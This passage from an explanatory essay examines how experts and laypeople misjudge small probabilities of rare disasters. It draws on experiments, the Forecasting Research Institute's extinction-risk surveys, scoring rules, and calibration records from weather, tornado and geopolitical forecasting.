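When people see rare events as often as the odds imply, the gap shrinks, but in many studies it doesn't vanish, so small samples can't fully explain it. Wulff and colleagues reviewed experiments that had reduced or removed the sampling error, and the remaining gaps ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points. They also picked out the cases in their own data where people happened to see roughly the right frequencies, and found a gap in five of the six problems they could check. de Palma, Abdellaoui and colleagues (2014), in *Beware of black swans*, also concluded that a robust gap remains without sampling error.

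Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tried to separate the causes in a single experiment. They asked 198 people to choose between sure sums of money and gambles on the colour of a card. One group read the percentages of each colour. The other four groups saw the cards one at a time:

- One group saw all 40 cards in the deck, knew that it was the whole deck, and had a record of the cards on screen.
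- Another saw the whole deck but had no record to look back at.
- A third saw all 40 cards and the record, but didn't know that this was the whole deck.
- The last group saw only 18 cards, so the colours they saw couldn't match the true percentages exactly.

The overall gap was 9.35 points, close to the average in earlier work. A sample with too few of the rare cards was the only single cause with a statistically clear effect on these choices. When people saw the whole deck, they gave rare events too much weight, much as the people who read the percentages did. Some signs pointed to a smaller gap when people had no record, so memory may play a part. With only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed other small effects.

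People learn less from even a fair sample than from a stated probability. A manager who has seen one success in five product launches doesn't know that the chance of success is 20%, since the true figure could well be 10% or 40%. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, tested whether this matters by adding to the usual two groups a third that read a record of results somebody else had drawn. In experiments with 214 students and 299 online workers, about a third of the gap came from having to infer the odds from a sample. The rest came from drawing the sample in person, although that part was not statistically significant. Their main analysis left out cases where people never saw the rare outcome, which is the usual situation with catastrophes.

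Researchers therefore still disagree about whether people give too little weight to the rare events they have seen. Of the published estimates that Wulff and colleagues collected, 12 showed underweighting after experience and 14 showed overweighting. There is much better evidence that people give rare events too little weight compared with the true odds, because their experience contained too few of those events. This second problem matters more for judging an expert's number because it distorts the expert's belief about the odds, while the disputed effect concerns how people use such a belief afterwards.

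### Expecting a loss and betting against it

People can overestimate the chance of a rare loss while choosing as if it won't happen. Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, had 24 students choose between two buttons 100 times, with money at stake each time. One button always lost 3 points. The other had a 15% chance of losing 20 points and otherwise lost nothing, so both lost 3 points on average. In the last 50 rounds, the students also estimated the chance that the risky button would lose 20 points next time.

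The students' average estimate of the chance of a loss was 27%, although the loss had come up only about 16% of the time. If 27% had been right, the risky button would have lost an average of 5.4 points a round, nearly twice as much as the safe one. The students still chose it in 80% of those rounds. Individually, 15 of the 24 students both overestimated the chance of a loss and preferred the risky button.

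After a loss, students thought another was less likely to follow immediately, yet they chose more cautiously. Barron and Yechiam saw a similar pattern in a field study. After suicide bombings, people believed the risk had fallen but behaved more carefully.

*Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events* (Szollosi, Liang and colleagues, 2019) reproduced the main result and offered an explanation that makes people look less confused. Most participants seemed to believe that the losses followed a pattern, and tried to predict each round separately. A person who does this will expect no loss in most rounds and choose the risky button in those rounds. Their estimates will also swing up and down as they look for the pattern. Because there is much more room above 15% than below it, the swings raise the average. Choices followed beliefs for 83% of participants, who picked the risky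 button less often when they thought a loss was more likely.

The overestimates depended on how the researchers asked. When people had no choices to make and earned money only for accurate estimates, their average came much closer to 15%. When Szollosi and colleagues asked afterwards how many losses people had seen, the average answers were about 15, and the true number was 18. It may help to ask a specialist how many such events they know of, and over how many years and places, before asking how likely one is next year. The count is easier to check and shows how much experience the estimate is based on.

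### What carries over to experts

None of the experiments above tested specialists on their own subject. The participants were mostly students and online workers playing for small sums. A hydrologist has usually read the flood statistics, knows that 30 years is a short record, and may have a physical model of the river. This should protect against the simplest sampling error, but the experiments didn't measure how well.

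Hertwig and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which doctors properly used base rates, meaning how common each condition is, when they had learned them from their own patients, but not when they received them as numbers. Experience can therefore help experts judge how common something is, but they often have too little experience of rare harms. Between 2 and 16 of every 10,000 people who receive the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella have a seizure caused by fever. Hertwig and Wulff calculate that, at the lower rate, a doctor would have to give 23,024 vaccinations to be 99% sure of seeing at least one case.

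The doctor also has the published figure, which may conflict with the doctor's own experience. In Hertwig and Wulff's review of the research, experience often has more influence. A 2008 experiment by Barron, Leider and Stack found that a warning has more influence if it arrives before people start making decisions than after a series of safe ones. Another team examined 14 well-known quirks in how people choose when they know the odds. Most disappeared or reversed after a few rounds with feedback, even though people could still read the full odds.

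Uneventful experience may also explain why experts' warnings have so little effect. Nearly 800,000 people live in the most dangerous zone around Mount Vesuvius, despite severe warnings from volcanologists and offers of cash to move. The volcano last erupted in 1944, so most of them have never seen it erupt. A study of nearly 1,300 settlements found that people moved to safer ground after major floods, but the second generation moved back towards the river. In both cases, people may also have had good reasons to stay or return, such as jobs and fertile land. An official who rejects an expert's figure as alarmist may likewise be relying on uneventful experience, so the official's calm is weak evidence that the figure is too high.

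Near misses can make a career much more informative. Suppose a plant's main cooling system fails once every 20 years on average, and its backup fails one time in ten when needed. The plant then has a 1-in-200 chance of disaster each year. Over 30 years, only 14% of specialists at such plants would see a disaster, but 75% would see at least one near miss, in which the main system failed and the backup worked.

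People can draw opposite conclusions from the same near miss. When a plant's main system fails but its backup prevents a disaster, an engineer should usually raise the estimated risk of disaster, unless the plant then fixes the fault. The main system's failure is much stronger evidence than the backup's success. The failure is ten times as likely in a given year if such failures happen once in 20 years as it is if they happen once in 200. The backup's success is 90% likely if it fails one time in ten and 99% likely if it fails one time in 100, so one success barely helps to tell these apart. An engineer who counts only disasters will record another safe year, and may also conclude that the backup is reliable. When an expert cites a clean safety record, it is therefore useful to ask whether they counted near misses, and whether they treated them as evidence of safety or of danger.

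Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024) point out in *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* that no one alive to think about human extinction has experienced it. They suggest that this probably strengthens people's tendency to underweight rare events they haven't experienced. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it applies most clearly to people who judge by experience. Experts have to estimate the probability of extinction from models, theories or comparisons with lesser disasters, and their estimates could be too high or too low.

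## Checking how the question was put

Two experts with the same experience and evidence can give different numbers because they were asked different questions. Suppose a town council is worried about its 4-metre levee. It can ask a hydrologist how likely the river is to rise above 4 metres next year. This is a named-event question, which asks for the probability of a specified event. Or it can ask what level the river has only a 1% chance of exceeding next year. This is a quantile question, which fixes the probability and asks for the value. A hydrologist who answers "1%" to the first question should answer "4 metres" to the second.

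People are rarely that consistent. They tend to overestimate the probability of a rare event when it is named. When asked for a range for a quantity, they tend to make it too narrow, so they give the extremes too low a probability. If experts do both, the hydrologist could overestimate the risk when asked for the probability of a named event and underestimate it when asked for a range.

### Naming a rare event

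Most of the evidence on named events goes back to *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), which gave the public its reputation for exaggerating small risks. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, judged how often 41 causes of death occurred. They overestimated the small frequencies and underestimated the large ones. They also judged some causes to be more frequent than others that were equally common, possibly because they had heard more about them or found them easier to remember or imagine. These biases persisted even when Lichtenstein and colleagues told people to avoid them.

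Part of this is now disputed. The 1978 study concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes of death, such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimate undramatic ones, such as diabetes. Pachur re-examined that conclusion in *The perception of dramatic risks* and concluded that there was bias in the media but not in people's minds. That argument is about which causes people exaggerate, so it does little to weaken the broader finding that people overestimate small frequencies.

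People also take an event more seriously when they can easily imagine it. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder where the defendant's DNA matched the evidence. The jurors gave more weight to the defence that the match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people who would match too. A question about a catastrophe often describes how it would unfold, which may have a similar effect.

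Naming an event doesn't always raise people's estimates of its probability, though. Plous, in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, gives two examples of officials putting the probability of a named disaster very low. Two months before the Chernobyl accident, Ukraine's power minister gave the odds of a meltdown as one in 10,000 years. NASA officially estimated that one space shuttle launch in 100,000 would end in catastrophe, and *Challenger* then exploded on the programme's 25th mission. If NASA had been right, the chance of losing a shuttle in the first 25 launches would have been about 1 in 4,000. At a risk of 1 in 100 per launch, it would have been 22%. This one accident was therefore strong evidence against NASA's figure, unlike the single flood in the earlier example.

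These are again disasters that happened, and the minister and NASA were both answering for the safety of their own machines. But the cases show that the 1978 result doesn't always hold. The people in that study were judging things that kill somebody every year, and may have had trouble mainly with the size of the numbers, whereas an engineer who thinks a reactor can't melt down is wrong about what can happen.

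### How noise near zero raises the average

A group's mean estimate of a rare event's probability can be far too high even if nearly everyone in the group is right. Suppose the true probability of a disaster is 0.1%. Nine people in ten say 0.1%, and the tenth says 5%, perhaps by misreading the question. The mean answer is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%, almost six times the true probability, while the median is 0.1%.

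When the true probability is 0.1%, an estimate can be too low by at most a tenth of a percentage point, but it can be too high by much more. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls this an end-of-scale effect. Errors near either end of the scale tend to push estimates towards 50%, so people overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones.

It therefore matters whether a survey reports the mean or the median. The median works better when the unusual answers are mistakes, as they are here, but the mean works better when those answers come from people who know something the others don't, like the few river specialists in the earlier example who had seen a flood.

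Noise can also make the same set of answers look too high or too low, depending on how one sorts them. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed that random error in otherwise accurate judgments could produce two seemingly contradictory results. Researchers who started from the true probabilities had found that people's answers were too close to the middle. Those who started from the answers, and checked how often people were right, had found the answers too extreme.

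To see how, suppose experts rate 10,000 hazards that each have a 0.1% chance of striking in a year and 1,000 that each have a 5% chance. They rate 90% of each group correctly and give the rest the other group's number. If we pick out the hazards whose true chance is 0.1%, their average rating is 0.59%, so the experts seem to overestimate small risks. If we instead pick out the hazards that the experts *rated* at 0.1%, we get 9,100, including 100 whose true chance is 5%. On average 14 of the 9,100, or 0.15%, will strike in a year, so the experts seem to underestimate small risks.

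Someone who has been handed an expert's number is in the second position, since they know the rating but not the truth. How far they should correct it depends on how common the two kinds of hazard are:

| Hazards at 0.1% | Hazards at 5% | True average of those rated 0.1% | True average of those rated 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.59% | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.15% | 2.4% |
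| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.11% | 0.50% |

In the bottom row, a rating of 5% is ten times too high on average, even though the experts are right nine times in ten. This is because there are so many safe hazards that mistakes about them outnumber correct ratings of dangerous ones. In the top row, a rating of 0.1% is about six times too low. Noise is therefore a reason to move a very small estimate up and a surprisingly large one down, but how far depends on the usual level of such risks, which people disagree about for catastrophes without precedent.

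Some psychologists dispute the noise explanation. Harvey (1997) objected that its supporters use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain. In 2000, *Psychological Review* published a critique of Erev and colleagues, *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* Marchiori, Di Guida and Erev (2015) have since proposed that people's opposite errors about rare events come from two distinct sources. An expert's judgment could therefore be both noisy and biased, and correcting for the noise would leave the bias in place.

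### What the question lists and what it leaves out

Amos Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler argued in 1994 that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. When a question breaks an event into parts, which they called unpacking, the probabilities people give the parts tend to add up to more than the probability they would have given the whole event, as happened with the options traders.

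Unpacking a question into separate causes can make an estimate better or worse. Someone who gives a low probability to "a nuclear accident" may have forgotten about floods in the generator room, and a list that includes them would improve the estimate. But each item also adds noise. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening, made up of ten separate causes with a 0.1% chance each. Suppose also that one person in ten answers 5% to any question, and everyone else answers correctly. The mean answer is 1.4% when people are asked about the disaster as a whole, but the mean answers for the ten causes add up to 5.9%, even if the list reminds nobody of a cause they had forgotten.

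The number of categories in a question also matters. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022), a review of structured procedures for getting probabilities from people, describes a tendency to spread probability evenly over the categories, which gives unlikely ones too much and likely ones too little. Suppose an expert believes a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance but moves 5% of the way towards an even split. If the choices are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", an even split would give each 50%, and the expert will say 2.6%. If the catastrophe is one of ten listed outcomes, an even split would give each 10%, and the expert will say 0.6%.

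Lists can also lower an estimate. In some experiments, people judged an outcome less likely after learning the probability of each pathway to it, perhaps because they had just read a series of small numbers. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original data and found that a small subset of people who gave extremely low answers accounted for a substantial part of the effect. They suspected that these people had misunderstood the probabilities. As in the example of the tenth person who says 5%, a few confused respondents can produce what looks like a general bias.

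For experts, omissions from the list are probably the more serious danger. Engineers often estimate the risk of an accident with a fault tree, a diagram that branches into the ways a system could fail. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers left out some of the main branches, people should have moved the probability of those branches to the branch for all other problems, but they moved far too little. Car mechanics made the same mistake, even though they knew what goes wrong with cars.

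Adding up listed scenarios may therefore give too low a total even if each scenario's probability is too high. Suppose a safety report lists three ways a plant could melt down, each with a 1-in-30,000 chance per year, for a total of 1 in 10,000. If each estimate is one and a half times the true chance, the listed routes really add up to 1 in 15,000. If the routes nobody listed are together twice as likely as the listed ones, the true total is 1 in 5,000, double the report's figure. When an expert's number is a sum like this, it helps to ask how much of it they set aside for causes they hadn't thought of.

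### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

By far the largest effect of this kind involves human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters forecast global catastrophes. FRI also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, explained the results to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

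The public's median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. Both figures were between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates. Karger first wondered whether the researchers had learned anything by asking the specialists.

The researchers then went back to people from the same sample and showed them the known probabilities of ten familiar events for reference. These included a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random American newborn becoming president (1 in 10 million). The respondents filled in the X in "1 in X" for each catastrophe. Their median estimate for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and their median estimate for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

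In a follow-up, the researchers removed the lowest reference probabilities from the list. Several people then chose the lowest number left. Karger thought these people might be very badly calibrated, or might only have meant that the risk was very low.

The survey is good evidence that the 5% did not reflect a precise belief. A person who believed in a 1-in-20 chance of extinction enough to act on it would hardly lower their estimate to 1 in 15 million after reading about lightning. Karger suspects that people who state a low probability often can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000. He gives the example of an interview with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, about the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Khan wanted to be an optimist about it, and answered "Maybe like 15%" when the interviewer asked whether that meant zero.

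But the survey doesn't show that 1 in 15 million is closer to the truth. The people who chose the lowest number available would presumably have chosen a lower one if they could, so the median depends partly on the lowest option the researchers offered. The figure is also hard to believe. If a species like ours lasted a million years on average, natural causes alone would give it about a 1-in-13,000 chance of dying out between 2022 and 2100. That is more than 1,000 times the public's second estimate, even without counting nuclear war, engineered diseases or AI.

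The second survey both added a list of reference probabilities and changed how people answered, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from each. People may think in whole numbers from 1 to 99 when answering in percentages, but write a long row of zeros when answering in the form "1 in X". Other research on formats doesn't settle how much this mattered. According to Denes-Raj, people judge a 1-in-20 chance to be smaller than a 10-in-200 chance, although the two are equal. The same chance therefore seems smaller as "1 in X" than when written with larger numbers, so people who wanted to convey a particular feeling of risk should have chosen a somewhat higher probability in this format, not a much lower one.

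Reference probabilities can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the correct figure of around one in 50,000. This was one person answering one question, but it shows that a reference can make an estimate more accurate. The risks from lightning and stings are similar enough that knowing one helps people estimate the other. The odds of becoming president give people only a sense of how small a probability can be, because they have nothing to do with whether humanity will survive.

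AI's share of the public's estimate of total extinction risk changed much less than the other results. Comparing medians, it was 40% in the first survey and 50% in the second. People may have a rough sense of which dangers are worse without having any idea how large the risks are. If the same is true of experts, their rankings of risks deserve more trust than their percentages.

As of the interview in September 2024, FRI had not tried the reference probabilities on experts or superforecasters. There is good reason to expect a smaller effect on them, since many experts had already settled on a number before the tournament and superforecasters have practice with probabilities. But the effect on the public was so large that a small fraction of it would still matter. If the factor by which experts' estimates fell were a ten-thousandth of the factor for the public's AI estimate, it would be 60,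 enough to turn 6% into 0.1%.

A few months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters need answer options that let them express very small probabilities reliably. They also proposed training people in simulated worlds, where they could practise judging probabilities below 1%. Standard tools aren't much help at that scale. Falconer and colleagues describe one that uses a wheel with a grey area. The expert chooses between a prize if the wheel lands on grey and the same prize if the event happens, and the researcher adjusts the grey area until the expert finds both equally attractive. For a probability of one in 10,000, the grey area would be 0.036 degrees wide, too narrow to see.

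Researchers can test question formats by asking about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges, and checking which format gives the most accurate answers. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) was already looking for better ways to elicit low probabilities in 2023, when it asked for advice in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. By the time of the interview, Pavel Atanasov, one of Karger's co-authors, was leading a large experiment of this kind. A few hundred people had taken part, and some formats seemed to produce more accurate forecasts than others, though Karger didn't know whether that would hold up. None of FRI's posts on the Effective Altruism Forum up to November 2025 announces the results. There is no tested rule yet for converting an expert's 5% into the number they would have given in a better format.

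### Asking for a range

Quantile questions usually ask for a range. An expert might say there is a 90% chance that next year's highest river level will be between 2 and 4 metres, which leaves a 5% chance that it will be above 4. The decision analysts Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, who did some of the early work on such ranges, called it a surprise when the true value fell outside the range. A well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges should produce surprises 10% of the time.

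Most people get far more surprises than that. Collins reports in *Overconfident about overconfidence* that when people give a range they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, it typically contains the right answer only about half the time. Experts also get too many surprises in their work. Falconer and colleagues cite research in which as few as 65% of experts' 95% intervals contained the true value, so there were up to seven times as many surprises as there should have been. Psychologists call this excessive certainty overprecision, and Moore and Healy (2008) found in *The Trouble with Overconfidence* that it is more persistent than the other kinds of overconfidence. The other kinds, such as thinking oneself better than other people, reverse on some tasks.

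A narrow range is an underestimate of tail risk. Take the worst of those results, in which 35% of true values fell outside the 95% ranges. If the misses were evenly split, 17.5% were above the top of the range, where the experts had left room for only 2.5%. What happens further out depends on the shape of the expert's beliefs. As an illustration, suppose both the expert's beliefs and the truth follow a bell curve with the same centre, and the expert's curve is only too narrow:

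| Chance the expert gives to exceeding a level | True chance of exceeding it |
| --- | --- |
| 2.5% | 17.5% |
| 1% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 4% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% |

The error gets worse at more extreme levels. An expert whose ranges are about half as wide as they should be would put a one-in-a-million chance on something that happens more than 1% of the time. Few hydrologists are this overconfident about their own river, but this effect explains how someone can know a subject well and still be very wrong about its extremes.

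Real quantities often don't follow a bell curve. Floods, wars and financial losses, for example, have fat tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. *Expectations Formation with Fat-Tailed Processes* (de Silva, Larsen-Hallock and colleagues, 2025) examined forecasts of companies' sales growth and concluded that the forecasters didn't fully recognise how far sales growth departs from a bell curve. An online forecasting experiment gave similar results. Someone who makes this mistake could get the middle of the distribution right and still misjudge the tail.

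A training course for intelligence analysts provides partial evidence on whether overconfidence depends on how the question is put or on who answers it, because the same analysts did two tasks. When they gave ranges, they were overconfident before the training and better calibrated afterwards. When they chose between two answers and said how sure they were, they were underconfident before the training and more so afterwards. Analysts who improved at one task were no more likely to improve at the other. The course seems to have made them less confident in general, which improved their calibration when they gave ranges but worsened it when they chose between answers.

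This evidence from professional analysts supports the idea that the form of a question can reverse the direction of the error. But the analysts chose between two answers rather than estimating the probability of a rare catastrophe. A proper test would ask experts for the probability that a quantity exceeds some extreme level, ask them separately for the level it has a given small chance of exceeding, and compare both answers with the outcomes. Until someone does that with enough experts, it is reasonable to expect the same reversal when experts judge disasters, but it has not been established.

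*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, by Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, came closest to this, though it tested members of the public and used less extreme values. In the study, 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate. In one format, people divided 100% among five bins, from below 80 roubles to 95 or above. In the other, they gave the values they thought the rate had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding.

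The quantile answers were a more reliable guide to who was good at forecasting. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first survey and in the fifth was 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for probabilities. However, some people found the quantile format confusing and gave values that went down when they should have gone up. Reliable answers can also be consistently too high or too low. And the most extreme values in the survey had a 5% chance, so we can't tell from it which format is better for something with a chance of one in 1,000.

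Even when a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, experts can be asked quantile questions about its date or death toll. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts did this with dates in its survey of AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, when a question had two versions, respondents were randomly assigned one of them. In the "fixed-years" version they gave the probability that something would happen by a certain year, and in the "fixed-probabilities" version they gave the year by which it would reach a certain probability. Because the assignment was random, any consistent difference between the two groups' answers must come from the wording. A council could do the same with its hydrologists, and a large gap between the answers would be a reason not to rely on either.

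### Why more best guesses don't help

Many experts give only a best guess, such as "about 1,000 deaths", without a probability or a range. Researchers call this a point forecast, and they often average several experts' point forecasts in the hope that the errors will cancel out.

Roger Cooke, who has spent decades comparing experts' judgments with what happened, thinks people shouldn't rely on experts' point forecasts, which are single-number estimates. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026), he used a large set of expert forecasts from several fields, all with known outcomes. The errors of the point forecasts had very fat tails, with extreme errors so large and frequent that the averages might never converge. Adding experts to the panel made its performance worse, and so did making the panel more diverse.

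A larger sample normally gives a better average, but it may not when some guesses are far off. Suppose a dam failure would kill 1,000 people. Nine experts guess between 500 and 2,000, and a tenth guesses a million. The average is then about 101,000, and the nine good guesses hardly affect it. Another ten experts might bring the average down, or they might include someone who guesses 50 million. Each new expert normally changes the average less than the one before, but one who makes an error this large can outweigh everyone else.

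When experts instead gave probability distributions, which show how likely each range of values is, larger and more diverse panels did help. Panels with better statistical accuracy also tended to have smaller forecast errors. Giving more weight to experts who had performed better on questions with known answers helped further. Cooke concludes that analysts should combine the distributions and never average the point estimates.

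That conclusion is about quantities and doesn't carry over directly to probabilities. A probability can't be higher than 100%, so one expert can't raise an average without limit. But when most of the estimates are very small, one expert can still raise it many times over. If 99 experts put a risk at one in a million and one puts it at 10%, the mean is about 0.1%, or 1,000 times the estimate of the other 99. The mean might be the right number to use if the hundredth expert has noticed something important, but nobody could tell that from the mean alone. A panel that reports such a figure should publish the individual answers with it.

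## Checking small probabilities against many outcomes

We can rarely tell from one outcome whether an expert's 1% was right, but we can with enough outcomes. Suppose an expert gives each of 100 independent events a 1% chance. If the expert is right, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens (0.99^100). If the true chance of each is 0.1%, there is a 90% chance that none happens. A record of no events in 100 is therefore only about two and a half times as likely if the expert overestimated the chance tenfold as if the expert was right.

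Researchers usually reject a claim when results like theirs would come up less than 5% of the time if it were true. By that standard, they can reject a 1% estimate as too high if it was given for each of about 300 possible events and none of them happened. The number of events needed is roughly three divided by the estimated probability.

| Stated probability | Chance of no hits in 100 events | Events without a hit needed to reject it |
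| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | about 3 million |

Smaller errors take more events to detect. If an expert says 1% and the true probability is 0.5%, it takes about 2,000 events to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the mistake. The events also have to be independent. If 100 banks would either all fail together or all survive, 100 forecasts about them provide no more evidence than one.

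The expert also has to give a number. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success, but they told President Kennedy it had a "fair chance", which he allegedly took to mean a higher chance. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, tell this story as a warning to intelligence analysts, who often use words such as "remote" or "unlikely". If an analyst calls both a 1% risk and a one-in-a-million risk "remote", nobody can check later whether the analyst knew the difference.

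### Two ways to score a forecast

Researchers compare forecasters with a scoring rule, which turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Some researchers add the squared difference for the event not happening, which doubles the score. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Under both rules, forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they believe.

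The Brier score is barely affected by errors about tiny probabilities. If a forecaster says 1% when the true chance is 0.01%, the error raises their score by (0.01 − 0.0001)^2 on average, or about 0.0001. The increase is the same if they say 0.01% when the true chance is 1%, and about the same if they say 50% when it is 51%. A forecaster could therefore be wrong by a factor of 100 about every catastrophe with little effect on their average score.

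The logarithmic rule penalizes both mistakes more heavily, especially the underestimate. Saying 1% when the truth is 0.01% adds about 0.0095 points to a forecaster's average loss, while saying 0.01% when the truth is 1% adds about 0.036, nearly four times as much. The difference comes from the rare occasions when the disaster happens. A forecaster who said 1% then loses 4.6 points, one who said 0.01% loses 9.2, and one who said 0% loses infinitely many and can never recover. Karger and colleagues recommended this rule for tournaments on threats to humanity because it is more sensitive at low probabilities.

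No scoring rule can make up for a lack of outcomes, though. If 100 independent events each have a true chance of 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of them will happen. If none do, a forecaster who said 0.01% for each will score better than one who said 1% under either rule.

Some scholars want to penalise underestimates of existential risk even more, because missing a real threat is much worse than raising a false alarm. Karger and colleagues disagree, because this would give forecasters a reason to report higher probabilities than they believe. They would rather collect honest forecasts and let policy-makers account for the greater harm of missing a threat when they decide what to do. They argue that if policy-makers ignore every risk below 1%, researchers should educate them rather than change the forecasts.

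### Rain and tornadoes

Weather forecasters publish probabilities every day and soon learn what happened, so their records are long enough to test. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, collected 169,163 rain forecasts for 42 American locations over 14 months. The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain in 4,930 of its same-day forecasts. It rained in about 270 of those cases (5.5%), far fewer than the nearly 1,000 that a 20% chance implies. The same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

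The cause seems to have been software. The company's meteorologists edited a description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program made the smallest changes to the underlying figures, including the chance of rain, that would fit the new words. Any chance of rain up to 29% counted as dry, so the program appears to have treated low probabilities much the same.

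Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, repeated the exercise with 12.8 million forecasts from three providers at 734 weather stations. Four regional tables based on these data, *TWC Southeast*, *TWC Central*, *TWC East North Central* and *TWC West*, give the results for The Weather Channel's forecasts from one to nine days ahead:

| Region | Forecasts | Rain after "0%" | Rain after "10%" | Rain after "20%" |
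| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Southeast | 365,282 | 7% | 12% | 17% |
| Central | 289,030 | 9% | 12% | 18% |
| East North Central | 116,125 | 10% | 11% | 14% |
| West | 193,845 | 4% | 11% | 16% |

The same company therefore gave probabilities that were too low at 0%, about right at 10% and somewhat too high at 20%. Rounding explains part of the problem at 0%. If the company rounds to the nearest 10%, then "0%" covers everything below 5%, which could account for the West but not for the other regions. The long-range forecasts, which people rarely edited, were much worse. In the East North Central states, it rained 21% of the time when the forecast nine days earlier had been 0%. That is close to the average for all the company's forecasts, so a 0% forecast that far ahead gave almost no information about whether it would rain.

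The National Weather Service's rain forecasts were too low on average. Its three-day forecasts for April to September averaged 15.8%, but it rained 21.9% of the time. Part of this error arises because the service doesn't display 0% and seldom displays 10%, and Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as 0%. A third provider, CustomWeather, forecasts in steps of one percentage point. Rain was usually more frequent after the higher of two neighbouring forecasts, so even a one-point difference can be informative.

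Tornadoes are rarer than rain, which makes them a better comparison for disasters. The US Storm Prediction Center publishes maps of the chance of a tornado within 25 miles of any point, starting at 2%. *Verification of Probabilistic Severe Storm Forecasts at the SPC*, by Kay and Brooks, checked the center's first trial of these maps, from March to December 1999. Dividing each map into squares gave 7,834 forecasts of 2% and 3,888 of 5%. Across tornadoes, hail and wind, the forecasters' low probabilities were slightly too low, and those of 15% or more were too high. But one storm system can cover many neighbouring squares, so these thousands of forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests.

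Later checks of the tornado maps show that whether low forecasts seem too low or too high can depend on how the maps are read. Herman, Nielsen and Schumacher, in *Probabilistic Verification of Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlooks*, examined 2,922 daily outlooks from 2009 to 2016. Where the forecast was 5%, a tornado occurred more than 10% of the time, so the forecasters seemed to have underestimated the risk. That method assigned a forecast of 5% to every point between the map's 5% and 10% lines. When the researchers instead let the probability rise smoothly from one line to the next, the low forecasts turned out slightly too high.

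In *Relating Convective Mode Information to SPC Tornado Outlook Verification*, Dean, Thompson and Smith of the Storm Prediction Center found that the probabilities in the Center's outlooks from 2006 to 2017 were close to right on average. Most of the 2% and 5% outlooks had fewer tornadoes than the forecast implied, but a few had far more. Someone who judged the forecasters by a typical day would wrongly conclude that they exaggerate, because the average depends on those few bad days. A panel that warns of financial crises or epidemics may also seem to exaggerate in a typical year and still be right on average, but nobody will see enough bad years to check.

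### A million forecasts about 500 questions

Forecasts of political events also provide a large record. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran forecasting tournaments on questions such as who would be Russia's next president. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers. The team found that pushing the pooled forecasts towards 0 or 1 could improve them.

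The method uses odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The researchers took the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds and raised it to a power they estimated from the data. A power above 1 moves the result away from 50%. With a power of 1.5, for example, a pooled forecast of 10% becomes 3.6% and one of 1% becomes 0.1%. The full method also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records. Mellers and colleagues report that it beat a simple average by as much as 60%.

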